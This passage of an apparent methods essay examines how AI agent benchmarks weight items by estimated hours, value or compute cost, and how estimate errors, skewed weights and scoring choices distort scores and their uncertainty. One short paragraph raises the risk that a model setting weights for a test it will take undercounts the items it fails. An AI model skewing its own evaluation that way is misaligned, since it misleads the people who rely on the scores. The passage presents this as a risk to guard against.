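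METR notes that 0.83 is higher than the developers' 0.67 in Anthropic's test, but METR's figure measures agreement with people's estimates, while Anthropic's measures agreement with tracked time. If METR's staff were as accurate as Anthropic's developers, and the model's estimates contained no information about the true hours beyond what was in the staff's estimates, the correlation between the model's estimates and the true hours would be about 0.83 × 0.67, or 0.56.

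METR attributes the overestimates partly to the model, which tended to count a session as successful if the user left without complaining and couldn't detect when a later session had undone the work. The staff were also specialists who would have been faster than a generic engineer.

The prompt assigns zero minutes to anything the agent failed to do. This suits METR's purpose, which was to measure time saved, but a lab should not copy it when setting weights. Every failed item would drop out of the total, and any agent that solved at least one item would score 100%.

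For OpenAI's usage study *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model, gpt-5-mini, estimate how many minutes of hands-on work each request to Codex would take an experienced person. Codex is OpenAI's platform for coding and other work. They used a sample of 0.1% of individual users who had allowed training on their data. The share of users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in the first half of 2026.

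To validate the estimates, Johnston and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. They were generally too long, which the researchers attribute partly to the speed of competitive programmers. The researchers conclude only that the model can tell an easy puzzle from a hard one, and the test supports that. A contest problem comes with a complete description and no existing codebase, so the test is very weak evidence of whether an "eight-hour" request would really take eight hours. If the estimates are twice the true times, the 25.6% refers to four-hour requests. The steep rise is easier to believe than the 25.6% figure itself. Both describe the work people requested, which was not necessarily completed.

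Epoch AI's analysis of 7,524 merged pull requests from the public Codex repository shows most clearly how much models' estimates differ. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how long an engineer would need to produce each change without AI. Their estimates put the changes in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a log scale. But on the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

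That kind of disagreement has little effect on a weighted score, because a constant ratio between two models' hour estimates cancels out. It matters much more when counting how often work reaches a fixed threshold, as Epoch AI does. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the core contributors' working days contained at least 24 estimated hours of work, and 25.1% contained at least 12. If the true hours were double the estimates, the share of days with at least 24 hours of work would be 25.1% instead of 8.2%.

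The models' near-perfect agreement on order is also limited evidence of accuracy, because they read the same description and code changes and could easily share a mistake. Epoch AI had no timed work to check their estimates against.

### How the error reaches the score

Random errors in the estimates that are unrelated to the agent's success only add noise, which mostly averages out. If an agent solves half of 100 equally long items, a rough calculation suggests that errors as large as Shape of Code's figures imply would typically move the score by about four percentage points.

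Errors in the estimates average out less when there are few items, or when a few items are very long. In the ten-item example, the agent solves the eight one-hour items and fails the 12-hour and 40-hour ones, so its true score weighted by hours is 13%. Doubling the estimate for the 40-hour item alone would lower the score to 8%, and halving it would raise the score to 20%.

Errors that are linked to success don't average out however many items there are. Take the failed items, and divide their total estimated hours by their total true hours. Do the same for the solved items. If r is the first ratio divided by the second, and S is the score with true hours, then

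score from estimates = S / (S + (1 − S) · r)

This is exact when every item either passes or fails. The errors have no effect when r is 1, but when r is below 1, the estimates undercount the work the agent can't do and the score is too high.

Suppose the estimates for the two failed items are half what they should be, so they weigh 6 and 20 hours. The agent's score is now 8/(8 + 26), or 24%, nearly double the true figure. The table shows what other errors would do to the same agent:

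| Estimates | Weights of the three sizes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1, 12, 40 | 13% |
| All doubled | 2, 24, 80 | 13% |
| The two long items overran by 20% | 1, 10, 33.3 | 16% |
| The two long items underestimated by half | 1, 6, 20 | 24% |
| Compressed to the square root of the hours | 1, 3.5, 6.3 | 45% |
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1 | 80% |

The 20% overrun that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report for large projects distorts the score only slightly here, and compression distorts it far more. Anthropic doesn't report how strongly Claude's estimates were compressed, so the square root is only an illustration, but it shows that a model's estimates could rank every ticket correctly and still more than triple the score.

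Agents tend to fail long items, so any method that underestimates long items will usually inflate their scores. Hidden difficulty can have the same effect among items that look equally long. Suppose a team estimates five tickets at four hours each. Four take three hours each, and the fifth takes 13 because of an undocumented dependency. If an agent solves the first four but gets stuck on the fifth because of the same dependency, it scores 80% with the estimated weights and 48% (12/25) with weights based on the actual times.

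Using a language model to set the weights adds another risk. A model that misses the hard part of a ticket might underestimate the effort and then fail the ticket when tested as an agent, so its failure would count for too little. None of the studies above tests for this, but it is a good reason not to let a model set the weights for a test it will take.

The bias can also go the other way. If agents do badly on tickets full of obsolete requirements, and estimators give those tickets too many hours, r will be above 1 and the score will be too low.

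### Making the estimates usable

Several independent estimates are better than one. Each estimator should answer the same precise question, such as the average hours of active work for an engineer who already knows the code, without seeing the agent's result, the original estimate or anyone else's answer. Shuffling the tickets for each person keeps a large ticket from inflating everyone's estimate of the same neighbouring ticket. Epoch AI does something similar with models, taking the median of the three model estimates. This protects against one estimator's odd answer, but not against a mistake they all make, and compression could well be one.

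To find a shared mistake, a lab has to time some of the work. It could pick a random sample of items, have engineers do them by hand, and compare the hours with the estimates. The sample has to include items the agent failed, so that the lab can check whether the estimates are further off for those than for solved items. If the failed items took twice as long as estimated and the solved ones took as long as expected, doubling the weights of all the failed items would bring the 24% in the example back to 13%. The lab should also check short and long items separately, which would reveal compression in the estimates.

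A sample of 25 solved and 25 failed items of similar length would let the lab estimate r to within about 24% either way (one standard error), if errors are as large as Shape of Code's figures imply. That is precise enough to detect a twofold bias but not a 20% one. Timing all 50 items would take 300 hours of engineers' work if they average six hours each. For older tickets, using activity logs corrected with diaries would take less work. Correcting the weights afterwards looks more promising than putting examples in the prompt, because Anthropic's ten examples helped little.

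Wide duration bands avoid implying more precision than the estimates have. Epoch AI sorts its results into bands of under 6 hours, 6 to 12, 12 to 24, 24 to 48, and 48 or more. When it reran the estimates for 20 pull requests with more reasoning, the median estimate changed by about 10%, but only one pull request changed band. A band whose upper limit is twice its lower limit is narrow compared with a 2.5-fold disagreement between models, so a lab relying on a single model might want bands whose upper limit is four times the lower.

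Every item in a band can then have the same weight, preferably the mean of the timed items in it. This rounding adds little error. Shape of Code calculates that a perfect estimator who had to round to between one and five whole points, at an hour a point, would be off by 14–17% on average. The open-ended top band needs more care, but it usually has few enough items to estimate or time individually.

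A lab that can't time any of the work can still publish a range next to its result to show how much the result depends on the estimates. In the duration-band example, the imaginary team's agent completed 37% of the work, measured in estimated hours. If the estimates for the failed work were twice as high as they should have been, relative to the rest, the true figure would be 54%. If they were half as high as they should have been, it would be 23%.

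## How stable is a score when a few items hold most of the value?

Even accurate weights can produce an unstable score. Suppose a test has 99 items worth $100 each and one worth $10,000, for a total of $19,900. An agent that solves 50 of the small items and fails the large one scores about 25%. If it also solves the large one, it scores about 75%. With equal weights, solving the large item would raise the score by one percentage point.

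Value is heavy-tailed when most items are small but a few hold much of the total, as in freelance work. In *Remote Labor Index*, the most expensive project accounts for 16% of the total value. Manus, the best agent in the first results, completed projects worth 1.2% of the total. If it had also completed the most expensive project, its share of the value would have risen to 16.8%, while its automation rate would have risen from 2.5% to 2.9%.

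### From weights to a standard error

The standard error of a score is roughly how far it typically falls from the score the agent would get on an endless supply of similar items. To calculate it, start with one pass-or-fail item that the agent has a chance p of solving. The variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. Multiplying the result by a weight w multiplies the variance by w². If the items pass or fail independently, their variances add up. Dividing the sum of the weighted results by the total weight then divides the variance by the square of that total:

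variance of the score = p(1 − p) · sum(w²) / (sum(w))²

With n equal weights, the last part is simply 1/n. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is then √(p(1 − p)/n), the usual formula for a success rate. With unequal weights, the effective sample size takes the place of n:

effective sample size = (sum(w))² / sum(w²)

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / effective sample size)

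For example, three items with weights of 1, 1 and 4 have an effective sample size of 36/18, or 2. The 100 items in the opening example have an effective sample size of 3.9.

This formula assumes that the agent's chance of success doesn't depend on the weight. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for correcting biased survey samples, calls weights of this kind "haphazard". Agents often do worse on long items, so the assumption can fail. With S for the weighted score, a version that allows for this is

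standard error = √(sum(w² · (s − S)²)) / sum(w)

In the earlier ten-item example, the agent solves eight one-hour items and fails the 12-hour and 40-hour ones. The first formula gives 24 points and the second gives 10. The lower figure is hard to trust because it depends on the two long items happening to have the same result.

Both formulas also assume that items are independent, but ten large tickets from the same database migration might all fail for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) finds that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks.

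### Two hundred items that count as 21

Weights are log-normal when their logarithms follow a bell curve. The spread of that curve, σ, determines how unequal the weights are. With σ = 1.5, about one item in six is more than 4.5 times the median, and about one in 44 is more than 20 times the median.

If the median weight is m, the mean weight is m · exp(σ²/2), which is above the median because the large items pull it up. Squaring log-normal weights gives another log-normal set, with a median of m² and a spread of 2σ. Its mean is therefore m² · exp((2σ)²/2), or m² · exp(2σ²). Putting both means into the formula for n items gives

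effective sample size ≈ n · (mean of w)² / (mean of w²) = n · exp(σ²) / exp(2σ²) = n · exp(−σ²)

With σ = 1.5, exp(−2.25) is about 0.105, so 200 weighted items give about as much precision as 21 equally weighted ones. Near 50% success, the standard error rises from √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points, to √(0.25/21), or about 11 points. Getting back to 3.5 points would take about 1,900 weighted items.

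The effective size calculated from an actual batch of 200 will usually be higher than 21, because most batches don't include the rare giant items that the formula accounts for, though the next batch might.

### How skewed are published suites?

Published tables often give the mean and standard deviation of the weights, which are enough to calculate the effective size. *weightflow* (2026), a paper on a survey weighting tool, gives the formula as n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

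For GDPval's open subset of 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues report a mean task value of $398.46 and a standard deviation of $599.45. The squared coefficient of variation (CV²) is therefore 2.26, so when tasks are weighted by value, the effective sample size is 220/(1 + 2.26), or about 67.

Remote Labor Index and OfficeVal report medians instead of standard deviations. If their weights are log-normal, the effective fraction is (median/mean)². Remote Labor Index describes its prices and hours as roughly log-normal, and its prices imply a σ of about 1.5, so the example above is realistic.

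The table shows the effective sizes and the standard errors, in percentage points, for a pass-or-fail score of 50%:

| Suite and weight | Items | Effective size | Standard error, equal weights | Standard error, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval open subset, dollars | 220 | 67 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| GDPval full set, dollars | 1,320 | 110 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GDPval full set, hours | 1,320 | 144 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
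| Remote Labor Index, price | 228 | about 23 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Remote Labor Index, hours | 202 | about 32 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| OfficeVal, price | 100 | about 55 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| OfficeVal, hours | 100 | about 77 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

(The Remote Labor Index rows leave out projects with no recorded price or time.)

The figures marked "about" are rough. On GDPval, the log-normal shortcut would give an effective size of 42 instead of 67 for the open subset and 187 instead of 110 for the full set. The low figure for Remote Labor Index prices can't be much too low, though, because the $22,500 project alone limits the effective size to 36, even if all the other projects were priced equally to one another.

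GDPval's full set has six times as many tasks as the open subset but only 1.6 times the effective size, in large part because of a single $32,000 task. Without that task, the full set's effective size would be 168. OfficeVal's weights are much more even, so its change of leader is uncertain mostly because it has only 100 items.

Weighting by elapsed time would probably increase the skew. In the commercial software records described in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (2019), 51% of tasks started and finished on the same day, but some that needed relatively little effort took many working days.

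A scoring rule can also concentrate the weight without anyone setting a price. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which agents make real code run faster. The benchmark's scoring rule gives so much weight to tasks with little speed-up that a submission's worst ten tasks carry 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. If these were ordinary fixed weights, the effective size would be at most 29 tasks at 58.5% and 15 at 82.8%. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for very bad results, six of the eight submissions they compared changed rank.

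### Flattening the weights

The easiest way to steady a score is to make the weights more equal, either by capping them or by using their logarithms. In the opening example, this works almost too well. The last column shows the score of an agent that solves all 99 small items and fails the large one:

| Weights | Effective size | Weight held by the large item | Agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
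| Dollars | 3.9 | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Dollars, capped at $1,000 | 60 | 9.2% | 90.8% |
| Logarithm of dollars (base 10) | 99 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Equal weights | 100 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Large item left out | 99 | 0% | 100% |

The agent completed half of the work by value, and every steadier score hides that.

Logarithmic weights also depend on the unit. In dollars, the large item counts twice as much as a small one (4 against 2), but in cents it counts only 1.5 times as much (6 against 4). An item worth $1 has no weight in dollars. Square roots also flatten the weights and don't depend on the unit, but they are just as arbitrary as a measure of work.

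A cap distorts the score less when the weights are less extreme, but the bias it adds can still exceed the noise it removes. For the 200 log-normal items with σ = 1.5, capping each weight at ten times the median raises the effective size from 21 to 77 and lowers the standard error near 50% success from 11 points to under 6. But the cap also removes 28% of the total weight, all of it from the largest 6% of items, which hold almost half of the value. If an agent solves 70% of the items below the cap and 20% of those above it, its true weighted score is 46%, but its capped score is 56%. The cap removes about five points of noise but adds ten points of bias, and testing more items would reduce only the noise.

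If a lab uses a cap, it should choose the cap before seeing any results. Otherwise it could pick the one that favors its own agent.

### Learning more about the large items

Testing more large items reduces the noise without changing what the score measures. If a lab knows the hours for each of its past tickets, it can draw test items with probability proportional to hours. A 40-hour ticket is then 40 times as likely to enter the test as a one-hour ticket. The draw already accounts for size, so each drawn item gets equal weight, and the plain success rate estimates the score weighted by hours. With 200 items drawn this way, the standard error is back to 3.5 points.

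The drawback is that the sampled items are much longer, on average 9.5 times as long as items drawn at random when σ = 1.5. If the lab has to pay people to redo and time every item, the extra length cancels the whole gain, because each hour of human work yields the same precision as before. If the hours come from records, the lab pays only for preparing, running and checking longer items. The method also needs a good supply of large items. In the opening example, half of the draws would be the same $10,000 item.

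Sampling by duration band is a simpler way to do something similar. The imaginary team from the section on task length spends 30% of its hours on the 4% of items that take over eight hours. If it chose 200 items to test without regard to length, only about nine would be that long. Testing 50 items from each of the four bands instead, and weighting each band's success rate by its share of the hours, would reduce the standard error from about 4.8 points to 3.2, ignoring differences in length within a band.

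Reporting the bands separately is useful even if the lab can't add any items. A reader learns more from "50 of 99 small items, 0 of 1 large items" than from "25%". The total is no more precise, but the reader can see where the uncertainty comes from.

Running the agent several times on each large item reduces the effect of luck on the score. In the opening example, if the agent has a 50% chance on the large item, a single attempt moves the score about 25 points above or below its average. Averaging nine attempts cuts this to about 8 points. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly collected three outputs from each model for every task in GDPval's open subset, and three graders judged each output. But repeated attempts measure only how reliably the agent does that particular item, and the next large item may be quite different.

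Partial credit reduces the noise by making all-or-nothing results rarer. A pass-or-fail result at 50% success has a standard deviation of 0.5. If results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation would be 0.29, and the standard error for the 200 log-normal items would fall from 11 points to about 6. The effective size would still be 21, because partial credit doesn't change the weights.

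The case for partial credit is strongest when a task naturally produces a numerical score. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, the contest score separates the top ten agents, but all ten tie when runs are graded only on whether they match the median human. The researchers argue that partial credit fixes this problem, while a higher pass mark only changes where the ties occur.

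Fair partial credit is harder to give for a deliverable. The Remote Labor Index judges each project as a whole because, in early trials, work could meet the items in a detailed marking scheme and still fall short of professional standards. An engineer who receives 60% of a database migration may not save 60% of the hours, and finding and undoing the mistakes could even take longer than starting again. To estimate how much labour an agent could take over, partial credit should reflect the hours left to finish the job, which few marking schemes measure.

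### Intervals and leaving one item out

A confidence interval shows readers how uncertain a score is, but the standard methods work badly on small samples. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the usual 95% interval for a success rate on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. A weighted test with an effective size of 21 is likely to have the same problem, however many items it has. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula that works better on small samples. For an effective size of 21 and a score of 50%, the Wilson formula gives an interval of roughly 30% to 70%. This is only an approximation, since the formula assumes equal weights.

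Bootstrapping, another common method, redraws the items many times with replacement and calculates the score for each redraw. Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives intervals that are too narrow on small samples, and one dominant item makes this problem worse. In the opening example, the agent that solves 50 small items and fails the large one scores 25%, with a bootstrap interval of about 11% to 58%. Some redraws leave the large item out and others include it several times, but the agent fails it in all of them. The interval is therefore well below the 75% that the agent would have scored by solving it.

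Recalculating the score without the largest item takes little work and is easy to understand. Here the score would be 25% with the item and 51% without it, which shows that it depends on a single result. The lab should publish both scores, since permanently dropping the item would remove half of the value.

When two agents attempt the same items, it is better to calculate the interval for the difference between their scores, because items that both pass or both fail add almost no noise to it. If two agents with similar scores disagree on a fifth of the 200 log-normal items, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, compared with 15 if each agent had its own set of items. If the shared items were weighted equally, it would be about 3 points. A 10-point lead in the weighted score could therefore easily be due to chance.

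### Is the instability the truth about value?

One objection to all these remedies is that the instability reflects real differences in value. If one research result matters more than a thousand bug fixes, an agent that can produce it is far more valuable than one that can't, and its score should be much higher. A flattened score is steadier because it measures something other than the value of the work an agent can do.

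If a lab wants to know what share of last quarter's value an agent could have produced, and it tests every item from that quarter, the score has no sampling error. If one project held half of that value, a 50-point jump when the agent completes it is correct.

Most readers, though, want to know how the agent will do next quarter, when the large project will be a different one. A single success on last quarter's large project is weak evidence that the agent will succeed on the next. The weights are still right, but the score needs a wide interval, and the best way to narrow it is to test the agent on large projects from other quarters.

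A theoretical argument for shrinking some weights comes from Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*. They model a benchmark as a game in which a designer sets the weights and an AI lab decides how much to invest in improving its results. In the version with one item, the best weight is

weight = value · x / (x + r · v)

Here x is how much the lab's spending can improve the result, v is the variance of the result, and r is how strongly the lab dislikes risk. If x equals r · v, the item should get half the weight its value suggests.

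The reduction depends on an item's noise, not its size, so it doesn't justify a cap. A large item with a reliable result keeps nearly all of its weight. The reduction also exists only because a cautious lab invests less when items are noisy. If the lab doesn't mind risk, r is zero and the best weight is the full value. The argument therefore applies to benchmarks meant to steer what labs build. It doesn't justify flattening the weights when estimating how much work an agent could take over.

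For that estimate, weighting by hours also avoids some of the problem, because hours are usually less unequal than value. Suppose the research result took 400 hours and each of the thousand fixes took two. The result accounts for 17% of the hours, even if it is worth more than all the fixes together. An agent that can do every fix but not the research could do 83% of the labour while producing less than half of the value.

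## What is an hour of a frontier lab engineer worth?

At a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models, an engineer's work can decide whether thousands of chips produce anything useful. Multiplying hours by a wage leaves this out. An engineer's hour can be valued by the engineer's pay or by the cost of the computing they direct, and the two figures can differ by a factor of 80.

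### What labs spend on people and on chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on staff compensation from August to December 2025. If OpenAI had an average of 4,000 employees, each working 2,000 hours a year, that comes to $300 an hour. The figure falls to $240 with 5,000 employees, or to $200 if the 4,000 worked 60-hour weeks. Engineers probably cost more than these averages, which include recruiters and office managers. In a July note on pricing AI research, METR (2026) values the time of people who optimise a small language model at $150 an hour and warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower. The examples below use $250.

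Spending on research computing is often larger. Epoch AI breaks down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| | Period | Research compute | Staff | Compute per dollar of staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | up to $2.9 billion | at least $1.40 |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | $3.00 |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | $2.50 |

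(The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and the $2.9 billion includes other costs.)

At $250 an hour, these ratios put research compute at an average of roughly $350 to $750 per hour of staff time. The current figure may be higher. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $6.8 billion on research and customer computing in all of 2025. Some of that growth comes from serving more customers, so these totals don't show how fast research compute grew.

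Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that less than half of this spending goes to the training runs that produce released models. The rest pays for work such as experiments, where an engineer's everyday choices matter a great deal. Job candidates seem to know this, since TechSpot reports that engineers interviewing at OpenAI and other AI companies now ask how much computing capacity they would have, as well as what they would earn.

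### A two-hour bug with 10,000 chips waiting

Suppose a bug stops a training run on 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, and an engineer paid $250 an hour fixes it in two hours:

wages = 2 × $250 = $500

idle compute = 2 × 10,000 × $2 = $40,000

A 40-hour rewrite of a data pipeline costs $10,000 in wages. If items are weighted by pay, the fix counts for a twentieth as much as the rewrite. If the weight also includes the cost of the idle compute, the fix counts for four times as much as the rewrite.

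The $40,000 estimate holds only if the stalled chips sit idle, and they don't always. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run its Astra model. In the following week, the computing allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. If other jobs could recover 85% of the value of the 10,000 stalled chips, the bug would waste only $6,000 of computing.

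For a two-hour stoppage, $6,000 is probably too low. OpenAI's researchers had a week to find other uses for the chips, but an engineer who expects to fix a run within a few hours may not release them at all. The 85% is also only the share of chips that were reused, and the new work could be worth less than the original experiments. If it was worth 60% as much, the lab would recover about half of the value (0.85 × 0.6), and the bug would waste about $20,000.

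The $2 price can also be too low, because a lab that can't get more chips at any reasonable price loses more than the rent when 10,000 of its chips stop.

### What disappears with the hour?

Economists price an hour of work at its marginal value, which is what the employer would lose if it had one hour less. Suppose the first engineer on a team adds $900 of value an hour, the second adds $600, the third $400, the fourth $250 and the fifth $150. At a wage of $250 an hour, the lab hires four engineers. If it loses an hour, it drops the least valuable work and is $250 worse off. The team's average hour is worth more, about $540.

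The marginal value equals the wage here because the lab can hire as many people as it wants, and it keeps hiring as long as another hour adds more than it costs. If it could find only two suitable engineers at $250 an hour, the marginal hour would be worth $600, and the wage would be a poor estimate of its value.

A lab might also stop hiring early to hold down pay. Suppose ten engineers earn $250 an hour and an eleventh wants $275. If the lab has to match that for the other ten, the new hire costs $275 plus 10 × $25, or $525 an hour, so the lab would turn away someone who would add $400 an hour. Training time has a similar effect, since a new engineer may need months to learn the code. The marginal hour at a frontier lab is therefore probably worth more than its wage, but nobody outside the labs can say how much more.

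Each hour the run is stalled costs the lab $20,000, but that is the cost of leaving this bug unfixed, not the value of a marginal engineer hour. If the engineer who usually handles such bugs is ill, the lab takes someone else off less urgent work. It then loses that work, plus whatever extra time the replacement needs.

An agent that takes over the fix doesn't save the lab $40,000 either, because the engineer would have fixed the bug anyway. What it saves is

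saving = wage × hours freed + chip price × chips blocked × delay avoided × (1 − u)

where u is the share of the chips' value that other jobs recover. An agent that also needs two hours avoids no delay, so it saves $500 in wages. If the agent needs half an hour and the chips would otherwise sit idle, it saves the same $500 plus 1.5 × 10,000 × $2, or $30,500 in all. With u at 0.85, the saving would be $5,000. A weight based on the full $40,000 gives both agents the same credit.

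### Can more labour make up for fewer chips?

How much an engineer's hour is worth compared with a chip's hour also depends on whether a lab can replace one with the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so clever engineers can make up for missing chips by designing cheaper experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra engineers soon run out of chips to use. In the standard model,

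value of an engineer's hour / value of a chip's hour = k · (chips per engineer)^(1/σ)

where k is a constant. If the number of chips per engineer quadruples, the engineer's hour becomes twice as valuable relative to a chip's hour when σ is 2, but 16 times as valuable when σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the first empirical estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labour in frontier AI research. Compute and labour are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but strong complements, with σ close to zero, in an alternative model that accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu say their analysis is limited by the data, especially on research compute and wages, and they plan randomised trials to get a better answer.

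When σ is near zero, an engineer-hour doesn't have a single value. Suppose every experiment needs 10 engineer-hours and 1,000 chip-hours, and a lab has 1,000 engineer-hours and 100,000 chip-hours, exactly enough for 100 experiments. If the lab loses 10 engineer-hours, it can run only 99 experiments and leaves 1,000 chip-hours unused, but if it gains 10, it still runs 100. An hour is therefore worth a tenth of an experiment when the lab loses it and nothing when the lab gains it. The lab could have an agent do thousands of hours of engineering work and get no more research done, unless the agent found ways to use fewer chips.

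Later theoretical work treats the question as open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiments could be a strong complement to labour, but models only how AI labour replaces human labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes shortages of experimental compute, training compute, data and people. For example, if agents can help with only some parts of research, a shortage of people for the other parts makes extra compute for agents less valuable.

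The value of an engineer's hour also depends on the size of the project. METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their answers imply that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at METR's wage of $150 an hour. The run that METR started from took 85.56 seconds, so those 16 hours save less than one second. If the same idea saved 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run, it would be worth $1 million, or $62,500 for each hour of work.

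That price would be optimistic, because a trick that helps a small model may not help a large one. METR notes that labs may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before they can see how well a new training method works on a frontier model. But some ideas do carry over, such as Muon, a training algorithm invented for NanoGPT that is now in wide use.

METR also tested agents on the speedrun, and the agents' experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup encouraged wasteful experiments, so a better one would lower that share. Even so, a price that covers only working time could miss most of what this kind of research costs.

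### What OpenAI's researchers say they would trade

In November 2026, OpenAI published a survey that asked its researchers what they would hypothetically sacrifice to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute or, alternatively, 40% of its staff. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), the survey covered 101 people and the trade was for three months of access.

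The two percentages give a rough way to compare people with chips. If a median researcher considers a 30% cut in compute as bad as a 40% cut in staff, and output follows the simple rule

output = compute^a × headcount^(1 − a)

then 0.7^a must equal 0.6^(1 − a), which makes a about 0.59. Compute then contributes about 1.4 times as much as headcount.

To turn this into a price per hour, we need to know how much compute the team uses. If it uses $750 of compute for each hour of staff time, and that compute is worth what it costs, an hour of staff time is worth about $520, or twice the assumed wage. If it uses $350 of compute per hour, an hour of staff time is worth about $250, the same as the wage. These figures are only illustrative, because the rule fixes σ at 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two results, and the medians may come from different people.

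The survey is better evidence of what researchers believe than of what their teams would lose. The respondents work with the agents, though, and their answers are large. A median of 2% would have made it hard to argue that agents were doing much important work. Enthusiasm alone probably doesn't explain the answers, since The Rundown AI reports that people OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

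But nobody actually had to give up compute or colleagues. Researchers don't pay for their team's compute, and someone who thinks the team has too many people could offer to give up 40% of them without valuing agents very highly. The three-month limit also makes the trade easier. A team might manage with six people instead of ten by putting off documentation and training, but over a year those delays would cause problems. The team also keeps its agents, which could do some of the missing people's work, so losing 40% of the staff would probably hurt less than it would without agents.

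A lab could get much stronger evidence by testing the trade on its own teams. It could choose some teams at random to work without agents for a month, cut the compute of others by 30%, and compare what they produced. Research results vary so much from month to month that the experiment would need many teams, which may be why a survey is more attractive.

### Problems chosen for the delay they caused

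OpenAI has also chosen test problems based on how long they delayed its projects. OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test in its system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), consists of 20 research and engineering problems from inside the company, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. The model has to work out what went wrong using the code and the records of the run.

Selecting problems this way is a crude form of weighting. A problem that held up a project for a day gets a weight of one, and a problem that held it up for two hours gets zero. The bug in the example idled $40,000 worth of computing but would not qualify, while a fault that stopped 500 chips for 24 hours could qualify despite idling only $24,000 worth.

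The selection also makes the test harder than ordinary work. Suppose a team spends 950 hours on routine work and 50 on problems that cause long delays. An agent that can do 60% of the routine work but solve none of those problems would score 0% on a test like OpenAI-Proof Q&A, even though it could cover 57% of the team's hours. The score would still be informative, because it would show that the agent can't yet solve the problems that cause long delays.

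Once engineers try an agent on every new bug, any problem the agent solves in ten minutes never delays a project by a day, so it never enters the test. If a lab keeps updating the test with problems that recently caused delays, the test would then consist mostly of problems the lab's agents had already failed, and scores could stay low however much the agents improved.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has no separate section on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The closest test it describes is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. OpenAI says it chose bugs because they waste compute and make it much slower to test ideas, which is close to a cost-of-delay argument. Two of the GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, but solved only some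 of the difficult bugs.

These bugs are closer to everyday work than problems that stopped a major project, because a fault that takes a few hours can qualify. A lab that recorded how many chips each bug blocked could also report the results by chip-hours lost, which would show whether a model was solving the bugs that wasted the most chip time or only the minor ones.

### Four items at four prices

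The table prices a small hypothetical suite in four ways. The dashboard's engineer earns $150 an hour and the others earn $250. The stalled run blocks 10,000 chips for two hours, and the failed experiment blocks 100 chips for eight hours. The last column assumes other jobs recover 85% of the blocked chips' value.

| Item | Hours of work | By hours | By pay | By pay and idle compute | With 85% recovered |
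| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the stalled training run | 2 | 3% | 3% | 71% | 30% |
| Rewrite the data pipeline | 40 | 57% | 65% | 18% | 46% |
| Build an internal dashboard | 20 | 29% | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| Debug a failed experiment | 8 | 11% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

An agent that can only fix the stalled run scores 3%, 3%, 71% or 30%, depending on how the items are weighted. Switching from hours to pay barely changes the weights here because the wages are similar. Adding the cost of compute can move most of the weight to the stalled run, which takes only two hours to fix. Whether it or the pipeline rewrite then dominates depends on what is assumed about other uses for the chips.

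Compute-based prices also bring back the instability caused by a few very large weights, and they are harder to check than hours. Two engineers could agree on how long the fix took and still disagree on whether the idle compute cost $40,000 or $6,000, because that depends on whether there was other work to run on the chips.

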